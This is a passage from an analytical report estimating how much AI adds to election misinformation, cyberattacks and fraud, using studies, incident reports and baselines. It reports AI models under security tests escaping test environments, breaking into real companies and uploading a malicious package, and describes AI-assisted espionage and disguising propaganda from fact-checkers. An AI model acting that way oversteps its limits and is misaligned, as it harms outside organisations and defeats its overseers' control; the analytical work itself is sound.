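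Most of the site's content was background for about a dozen invented stories, including one in which Ukraine's president bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of the US Congress. The extra articles made the site look more like a newspaper, which may have made such stories more convincing, but the number of articles doesn't measure how many more people believed them. A careful claim would cover only production. In its first ten weeks with AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, probably in part because of AI.

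### Getting the material seen

Distribution may limit the effect of misinformation more than production does. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before 2024 that AI makes misinformation easier to produce but no easier to spread. In their study of the 78 cases, they add a supply-and-demand argument. People look for information that fits what they already think, so successful misinformation mostly reaches people who agree with it and already have plenty of it. Someone who reads 20 partisan posts a day won't read 200 just because 200 are available, so new posts compete with old ones for the same attention.

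This would explain why cheap fakes work so well, since people who want a story to be true don't examine the editing. Kapoor and Narayanan say the argument may fit best in close, polarised races where voters are already saturated with material. It is weaker where propagandists used to neglect voters because nobody on their staff wrote the language.

Some early campaigns ran into this limit. A Russian operation called Doppelganger used many social media accounts to push articles that were probably AI-written, and analysts at the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that they saw "at most" a handful of views per post. A campaign like that could produce ten times as many articles and still reach almost no one.

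AI can help with distribution in other ways, though. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. One Indian influencer explained that when many accounts post the same caption, fact-checkers and reporters spot a paid campaign. ChatGPT supplies hundreds of different captions for the same message. Human workers still did the posting because their labour was cheap, but the varied captions made the posts harder to detect.

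Researchers call the old technique CopyPasta and the new one AIPasta. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that repetition matters because people tend to find a claim truer the more often they see it. According to Daepp and colleagues, people in experiments were significantly more likely to mistake AIPasta for a real consensus than CopyPasta. This improves distribution, or at least helps the posts stay up long enough for people to see them.

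Interviewees described similar gains from translation and from turning text into video, which is harder for fact-checkers to trace. In Taiwan, errors in converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters to the traditional ones had long exposed foreign propaganda, and AI removes many of those errors. A team that could once work in one language can now work in several, so an assessor who studied only the country it first targeted would miss the increase.

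Chatbots have also become a channel for disinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda 33% of the time. The auditors chose the questions, though, and ordinary users may rarely ask such things. The fair baseline would be what the same person would have found with a search engine.

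### Fakes that nobody has to believe

Fact-checkers in both places had prepared for convincing fakes of candidates but saw few. Most of what they saw was either openly AI-made or flattering to the candidate. Daepp and colleagues sort this material into four kinds.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the candidate | "Soft fake": a clone of the candidate's voice singing | "Auth fake": a speech that the candidate had dubbed into another language |
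| Attacks the candidate | "Deep roast": a filter that turns the user into an angry, scolding candidate | "Deepfake": a speech altered to include something outrageous |

Indian creators gave practical reasons for being open about using AI. A hidden fake could lead to a defamation case or an arrest, and one AI entrepreneur began adding a visible watermark after a scandal over a fake video of an actress. An influencer who runs a popular page under his own name would lose his clients if they caught him cheating. Deception often wasn't necessary either. Political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team deliberately made an image "more cartoony" because viewers who liked the message didn't care whether the picture was real.

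Experiments tend to support him. Gallegos and colleagues, whose study PsyPost describes, found that labelling a political message as AI-made did not stop it from persuading people. In a study reported in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even among viewers who suspected a fake. Counting only the fakes that fooled people would therefore understate AI's part in persuasion, though not necessarily what AI added, because newspaper cartoonists have mocked politicians with obviously unreal pictures for centuries.

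Daepp and colleagues argue from their findings that the law, reputation and social context hold deepfakes back more than cost, quality and distribution do. I would not treat these as rival explanations, since a creator can face all of these limits at once.

The difference matters mostly for forecasting. Fear of a lawsuit restrains a known influencer or a local party but not an anonymous troll group abroad, so cheaper production should help the troll group more. Creators who agree to talk to researchers are also probably more careful than those who don't.

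### Persuasion under test

Whether a study finds that AI makes propaganda more persuasive depends on its control group. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* compared six real articles from covert foreign campaigns with GPT-3 articles on the same topics. The AI articles were nearly as compelling as the human ones, according to a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A propagandist who already had writers could therefore use GPT-3 to cut costs, but not to make the articles more convincing.

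Conversation gives AI more of an advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far people agreed with statements about British politics before and after a chatbot argued for one side. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading a fixed message by the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the fixed messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

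An assessor who used only that control group would attribute all 10 points to the chatbot. If a campaign would otherwise have sent voters a written message, only about 3 of the 10 are due to AI, assuming a human would have written the message about as well. It would be more useful to compare the chatbot with a canvasser who has the same conversation on the doorstep, but control groups that read a message or talk about something neutral don't allow that comparison.

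The effect also fades. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. That is long-lasting for a short chat, but a campaign that wants the full effect has to reach people just before they vote.

The effect of chatbots looks larger when compared with that of advertising. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on a study in *Nature* in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot in the late summer of 2024. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But the figure for ads came from other studies, and people talked to the chatbot because researchers had recruited them, whereas voters see ads whether they want to or not.

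Changing an opinion also differs from changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had a persuasive conversation with AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who chatted with it about a neutral topic. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so an assessor can't infer one from the other. Such conversations may also be hard to scale up outside a paid survey, according to the paper.

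In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. For the second, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

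Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the quiet persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, with a range from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

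The quiet chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest but were no more persuaded, so low exposure doesn't fully explain the result. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open conversation. Users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

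The ten-to-one gap is probably too large, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as the British effects did, about 0.14 would remain after a month, roughly four times the quiet effect. The experiment also tests only one threat, a company secretly steering its own chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for ordinary chatbots, but less certain for a campaign that uses AI to contact voters directly.

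Some invented numbers show how quickly the steps shrink the effect. Suppose 1% of a million voters have an openly persuasive conversation, 21% of them change sides, and 40% of those changes last until polling day:

1,000,000 × 1% × 21% × 40% = 840 votes

If a written message would have achieved 70% of that, AI added about 250 votes. The number would probably be lower for a choice between well-known candidates, because Velez and colleagues picked a policy on which few people have firm views. But 250 votes can decide a very close race, and the total grows in proportion to the number of people who have the conversation.

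That number seems to be small so far. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024, when many had feared a bad reaction from voters and the press. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI in 2024. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 such ads by early September 2026, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 220 videos and more than $137 million by October 11. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated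 ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave the final figure.

These totals for AI-involved spending mostly record what campaigns paid to show the ads, and a campaign with a fixed budget would have spent that money showing other ads. Some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. The more than 3,000-fold rise since 2024 therefore measures how fast campaigns adopted AI tools, not how much disinformation grew.

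The totals are also small compared with overall spending on campaign ads. Political advertisers had spent almost $3 billion by August 9, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, so the $80 million researchers had found by early September was under 3% of all spending. Researchers certainly missed some AI ads, since no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose them.

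More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no disclosure. The real share is probably higher, because the project found AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers, which makes undisclosed ads easier to miss. Campaigns have a reason not to disclose. In a New York University experiment that Engadget described, a thousand people watched ads for fictional candidates, and a label saying that AI had helped make an ad lowered their opinion of the candidate it promoted. In attack ads, the label hurt the sponsor more than the target. A study by a foundation of political consultants, reported in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, found that such labels increased mistrust even when an ad contained no AI. Consultants would prefer not to use the labels, but their finding is consistent with the New York University result.

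Some of the ads did things ordinary ads rarely do. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. An actor could have played the part, though less convincingly. The Texas Tribune (2026) showed an earlier ad from the Republican primary that depicted Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the paper that many people scrolling quickly mistake parody for reality.

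None of these counts measures the ads' effect on votes. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact was yet to be seen. Comparing races with and without AI ads would not settle the question, because party and campaign spending would confound the comparison. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending in the October count, and several of the ads appeared in the most expensive races.

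A randomised trial could give better evidence by showing some voters an AI ad and others an ordinary ad from the same campaign with the same message. The difference is likely to be small. If an ordinary video ad moves viewers by about one point, as the comparison in the *Nature* study implies, an AI version that worked a fifth better would add 0.2 points among the people who saw it. Detecting an effect that small would take a very large trial, and the effect would change the winner only in an extremely close race.

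Changed votes may not be the only harm. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more of their time rebutting fakes and that some voters may decide to believe nothing. This distrust could build up over several elections, and a trial comparing two ads would not detect it, because voters in both groups would already be affected by it.

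## Cyberattacks: shorter attack times, old weaknesses and new actors

Security companies and governments count break-ins more closely than anyone can count changed votes, so cyberattacks better show whether speed has changed outcomes. In a typical attack on a company, criminals find a way in, spread through the network, steal or lock the files, and demand money. AI can now help at every step. Recent cases include examples of all five ways AI can be involved in a harm, and one group of cases that fits none of them.

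| Case | How AI entered | What would probably have happened without AI |
|---|---|---|
| An unskilled seller in Britain offered ransomware that a chatbot had helped write (2025) | A new offender | He would have had nothing to sell, but his customers had other suppliers |
| A spying group used AI agents against about 30 organisations (2025) | More harm from the same people | Fewer targets in the same weeks |
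| A hacker had AI read victims' stolen accounts to decide how much to demand (2025) | Worse harm per victim | Ransoms less closely matched to what victims could pay |
| Gangs use a newly published flaw within days instead of weeks | The same harm sooner | The same break-in later, unless the owner fixed the flaw first |
| FunkSec, a gang of beginners, wrote its ransomware with AI (2024) | The same harm with a different tool | Ransomware from a leaked kit |
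| AI models under test broke into real companies (2026) | No human attack to help | No break-in |

### How fast attackers use a flaw

A software company that learns of a flaw in its product usually publishes the flaw together with a patch, an update that fixes it. Customers then have to install the patch before attackers develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to break in. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. The average fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, which means that attackers now start, on average, before a patch exists, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported.

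The average had already halved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI did not start the fall. Whether AI sped it up depends on the shape of the earlier trend. A straight line through the first two figures reaches about −4 days in 2025, close to Mandiant's estimate, so on that trend AI would have added almost nothing to the fall. If the average had instead kept halving every three years, it would have been about 14 days in 2025, three weeks longer than the estimate.

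The average can be negative only because it includes zero-days, flaws that attackers use before there is a patch. Information Security Buzz reported that zero-days made up 62% of exploited flaws in 2021 and 2022 and 70% in 2023. A larger share of zero-days lowers the average even if nobody works faster. If attackers always used zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 40 days after it, the average would be 2.8 days after the patch with 62% zero-days and 2 days before it with 70%.

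Mandiant's analysts thought the rise in zero-days might come from better detection or from attackers having more success with them. They also found no consistent link between when someone publishes a working exploit and when attackers start using it, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. AI is good at writing exploits, but if a free, finished exploit doesn't make attacks start sooner, writing the exploit was probably not what delayed attackers for many of those flaws.

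Other companies measure speed differently. Rapid7, a security company, looks only at serious new flaws and counts the days until the US government adds them to its list of exploited flaws (*Threat Landscape Report Infographic*). VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, includes flaws of any age. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) has the newest figures.

| Measured by | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
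|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average days from patch to first use | 63 (2018–19) | −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Median days from publication to the US government's list | 8.5 | 5 (2025) |
| Garrity | Median days from publication to first evidence of use | 120 (2025) | 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity | Share of exploited flaws in use by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |

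The last two rows are consistent, though they seem to contradict each other. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers used 336 of 884 exploited flaws (38%) within 31 days of publication in 2025, and 191 of 495 (39%) in the first half of 2026. The share that attackers first used more than a year after publication fell from 36% to 30%. The median dropped by a third mostly because these old flaws made up a smaller share, while the share used in the first month barely changed. The share that attackers used on or before the day of publication was also 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the 2025 figure looks more like a temporary rise than the start of a trend.

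Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45%, but the number of newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. Something other than the supply of flaws seems to have limited attackers. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months later, so the 10% figure may still rise.

### What else shortened attacks

Criminals have also reorganised. Some groups specialise in breaking in and hand the access to others, who lock the files and demand the ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the second group can start at once. This better division of labour would work just as well without AI. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's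 consulting business, wrote that the firm did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Defenders got slower at the same time. In its yearly study of breaches, Verizon (2026) found that 31% began with an exploited flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in finding flaws with AI, so that surge doesn't explain the change. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points to slower patching. The median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list, down from 38% a year earlier. In a race between attack and repair, only the ratio of the two times matters, so this delay helps attackers as much as working 34% faster would.

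AI may have contributed to that slip. Verizon attributes it to the growing number of flaws that customers have to patch, and researchers now use AI to find flaws. But this would be a different causal claim from "criminals attack faster with AI", and it would need a different remedy.

### Checking the agencies' forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on defending computer systems, has published forecasts that are now old enough to check. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), forecast that over two years AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods. It also forecast that AI would help beginners most in deceiving people, for example with fraudulent e-mails, and not at all in moving through a network after breaking in.

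The part about existing methods has held up well. In a study by Verizon and Anthropic, under 2.5% of attackers' AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, TechTarget reported. In November 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, still said the danger exists because attackers can now find and use old flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

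The forecast of more attacks is harder to check because the agency's proposed test doesn't separate AI from other causes. The 2024 assessment states that rising volume, complexity and impact "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". Slower patching and a better division of labour among criminals would produce the same rise, so the rise alone wouldn't show that attackers had used AI effectively.

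NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use, already down to days, would almost certainly shrink further. It has shrunk on Mandiant's measure but not, so far, on VulnCheck's measure of flaws exploited in their first month. The report also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, with skilled people still needed. By July 2026 an AI model in a test had broken into a real company's network on its own, so this forecast now looks wrong, even though no criminal was behind the break-in. However, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance on the British government's scale, so one such miss doesn't prove that the forecast was careless.

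The newest warnings are stronger. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) wrote in June that the timeline was "not years, it is months" (*The AI shift in cyber risk*, 2026). The NCSC expects attackers to use AI at scale on known flaws in old technology by 2028 (reported by Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, 2026). It also thinks AI-powered malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by then (reported by Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). Horne spoke of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly found flaws.

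None of these forecasts includes a baseline. The malware forecast could come true without AI adding any harm, if attackers used AI to write malware they would otherwise have bought. The number of incidents could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. To make AI's contribution testable, the agency would have to publish how many incidents it expected without AI.

### Thirty targets and a few break-ins

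In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which hackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions. The group broke into only a small number of its targets.

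*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of accounts it had banned, also covers the campaign. The AI surveyed the targets, broke in, moved through a network and prepared the stolen records for copying, and a person then ordered the final copying. The group used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods. The median banned account used 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. The group's methods were ordinary by this measure, but the campaign stood out for how much the AI did without waiting for a person.

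The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work AI did. It helps estimate the harm AI added only if a shortage of people limited how many targets the group could attack. If AI did 80% of the work and that share took no human time, the same people could handle five times as many targets. Without AI, they would have reached about six of the 30 in those weeks. If the other 24 were as easy to break into as those six, about 80% of the break-ins would be attributable to AI.

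Each of those assumptions could be wrong. A state can hire more hackers, and the group may have put its most promising targets first, so that AI mostly added less promising ones. The group might also have reached the other 24 organisations within a year or two. That delay could matter a great deal in espionage, because a trade secret or a negotiating position loses value with time.

Security researchers doubted how much the attackers had needed AI. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, asked in Ars Technica why attackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. They relied heavily on hacking tools anyone can download. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up,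 such as passwords that did not work. People had to check its results, so the attackers saved less work than the headline share suggests.

These are good objections to calling the campaign a new kind of attack. They are weaker against the claim that AI increased its scale, since a group with ordinary tools and an unreliable assistant can still try to break into more systems than one with ordinary tools alone. The public evidence for both claims comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

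### Beginners with working malware

FunkSec, a ransomware gang, appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other gang. The security company Check Point concluded that an inexperienced author had probably written its software with help from AI. The victim count is doubtful because some of the data FunkSec published came from other people's earlier leaks. The gang also demanded small ransoms, sometimes only $10,000.

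FunkSec could have obtained ransomware without AI. Established gangs rent theirs out for a share of the ransom, and in 2022 someone leaked the kit LockBit used to build its own, which would have given FunkSec better software for free. It could also have bought stolen passwords or access to company networks from other criminals. AI probably gave it a product under its own name, which let it keep the whole ransom without joining an established gang. That might have brought in a few people who would otherwise have stayed out, but it is a much smaller effect than causing the attacks on all 85 victims.

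The British seller in the table is a clearer case of a new offender. According to a report Anthropic published in August 2025, the seller charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware and seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude, so the business would not have existed without AI. But the customers could have bought ransomware from someone else. AI therefore caused the harm to their victims only where the low price or the quality attracted buyers who would not have bought elsewhere.

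Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using the model inside networks they had already entered, the stage at which the NCSC had expected beginners to gain nothing. Such uses were still rare. Only 54 accounts used the model to move from one machine to another, while 560 used it to write malware.

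The scores show growing AI involvement but not how many attacks AI added. Anthropic picked accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, and it acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also rates what an account asked for and what might follow, but not what the same person could have done without AI.

Much of what beginners make may not work, either. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, 16.5% more than a year earlier. AI-generated code accounted for much of the growth, and some of it was useless or misleading. But better models will produce less junk. The agent that solved every challenge in RAND's hacking trial for under $20 was already on sale in early 2026, so a beginner today has a stronger alternative to a rented kit than FunkSec had. An assessor should expect AI to account for a larger share of new offenders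 in 2026 than in 2024, and should not apply the conclusion about FunkSec to later cases.

### When the model is the intruder

In July 2026 an AI model under test found previously unknown flaws, got out of its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their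 surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The but-for test gives a clear answer here. No criminal had chosen these companies, and no attack was underway that AI could have sped up. Without the models, the break-ins would not have happened, this year or later. All of the harm is attributable to AI, which is true of almost no other case in this section.

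The testers' errors in setting up Anthropic's tests were also a but-for cause, because those break-ins would not have happened without them. A court applying Robertson's version of the but-for test, which imagines the defendant behaving just carefully enough, would look at the setup. So would a regulator writing rules for testing, since isolating a test is easier than making a model that never misreads its surroundings.

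The answer also depends on the baseline. A different model put through the same faulty test might well have done the same thing, since models from several developers did. The effect of any one model could then be close to zero, as with the gang that could use either of two models. Comparing the model with a human tester is harder. People hired to attack a system sometimes attack the wrong one, but a person who saw signs of a real company would have strong reasons to stop, including the fear of prosecution.

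A handful of break-ins is tiny compared with what criminals do in a year. But break-ins of this kind did not happen before AI agents, so there is no earlier rate to subtract when estimating the harm AI caused. To project future harm, an assessor would need to know how many such tests companies run and how often one goes wrong, and companies publish the accidents but not the number of tests.

### How far AI would have to take an attacker

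The useful comparison for attacks that have not happened yet is with the worst past attacks. Two GovAI studies from July 2026 make this comparison for worms and power grids, and reach quite different results.

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, start from two worms that destroyed or locked data in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and think that slightly different versions could have done about $100 billion. Both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. The leak works like a natural experiment because it made one thing the attackers needed freely available, and both attacks followed within two months.

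Halstead and Righetti conclude that the limiting step is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker a high level of control over the machine, and works on widely used software. Plenty of people are willing to use one. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers, until better security made such attacks too difficult for them.

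In 2025, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records were asked to compare two futures. In the baseline, AI stopped improving. In the other, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

| | Effect of the second future compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
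| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Roughly three times as high |
| Expected yearly damage from all such worms | Two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected yearly damage from the first major worm only | About $1 billion to $10 billion higher |

The first two rows come from survey respondents' direct estimates of the totals. The last row comes from a model that multiplies the number of willing and able attackers by the damage they would do. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and Halstead and Righetti offer the numbers as a guide to the order of magnitude. The baseline includes the AI of 2025, so the estimates leave out anything that AI had already added.

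The result also depends on AI reaching that level. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They did not think their threshold had been met in July, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they could not rule out that such a version would meet it. At the end of July, Limacher (2026), writing in *AI Worms* on a security company's blog, knew of no AI worm outside a laboratory.

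Respondents were also asked how the risk would change if vetted defenders got the model four months before everyone else. The median answer was that it would fall, but some doubted that four months was enough. Verizon's figures support that doubt. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, about a third of four months, yet organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

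The power grid is different. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack costing $100 billion would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The best-known one, in Ukraine in December 2015, gives a sense of the gap:

100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

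225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours, at most

A cyberattack in July 2026 reportedly shut down one British power-generating site for four days without affecting the wider supply, according to TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown*.

To get from these cases to the $100 billion one, attackers would have to combine many different skills and use them against dozens or hundreds of sites. The constraint is their capacity to run the whole operation, rather than any one thing they lack. Michael Sulmeyer makes a similar point about cyberweapons in general in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), writing that in practice attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to gather enough experts, and have rarely achieved broad, lasting results.

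GovAI therefore thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed only to prevent it. An AI that let unskilled people cause that much damage would probably create worse dangers in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to cause it, and fear of retaliation deters them outside of war, so the effect of AI help is unclear. An attack causing $10 billion in damage looks much easier, and GovAI suggests it as a more useful threshold.

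One objection applies more to the grid study than to the worm study. AI agents are getting better at running many operations at once, as the 2025 spying campaign showed on a small scale. If coordination is the constraint, general progress in agents would loosen it without any single alarming test result, so the absence of a narrow technical bottleneck is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Flaws that defenders found first

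Defenders have the same tools, and in 2026 they used them heavily. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 flaws in a single month, according to Martin. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, two of which attackers had already used. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that AI had found 75 flaws in its products in one month, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026). Attackers have also started using AI. The same article reports that Google found a zero-day exploit that it believes was the first developed with AI.

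Garrity checked how many of the flaws that people found with AI's help had been used in attacks. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws before attackers do, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published flaws, and attackers had used one of those. Garrity concludes that AI's impact on finding flaws has been "real but modest" and that the warnings were overdone.

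Low exploitation could also mean that companies fixed the flaws before attackers got to them. To tell the difference, an assessor would need to know how many of those flaws attackers would have found on their own, and that baseline is missing here just as it is for attacks. The share is probably small. If attackers would have used 1.4% of a thousand flaws, finding and fixing all thousand prevents 14 from being exploited. Defenders' totals therefore need the same discount as attackers' totals.

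A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where to look. Finding flaws used to be slow enough that customers could roughly keep up. Now that one update can contain hundreds of patches, installing them has become the limiting step. A web browser that updates itself overnight gets nearly the full benefit of AI that finds flaws ten times faster, but a hospital that can shut its systems down only once a month gets little and may end up worse off.

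The NCSC warned in 2025 of this coming split between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that do not. The US government has responded by telling its agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. If an attacker needs ten days on average to exploit a flaw, cutting the average repair time from 43 days to three would lower the attacker's chance of exploiting it before it is repaired from 81% to 23%, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

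## Fraud: rising losses and the share that needs AI

Fraud is usually measured in money lost, which is closer to the harm itself than the number of attacks, the measure used in most figures on cyberattacks. The best-known American series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people and businesses reported losing about five times as much in 2025 as in 2020. Fraud that used the internet or other technology made up almost 85% of the total, which also includes hacking.

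| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

### Losses were rising before chatbots

Fraud losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022. The early rise must have had other causes, such as the pandemic, which moved shopping, work and dating online. AI may still have contributed to the later rise, because growth might have slowed much more without it.

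How much AI seems to have added depends on which earlier trend the assessor extends. A straight line through the first three years reaches $19.3 billion in 2025, about $1.5 billion below the actual figure. If losses had kept growing by 57% a year, the average rate for 2021 and 2022, they would have reached about $40 billion, and the assessor would have to conclude that chatbots prevented $19 billion of fraud. The slower growth before the pandemic, about 32% a year from 2015 to 2020, would have brought losses to about $24 billion in 2025, also above the actual figure.

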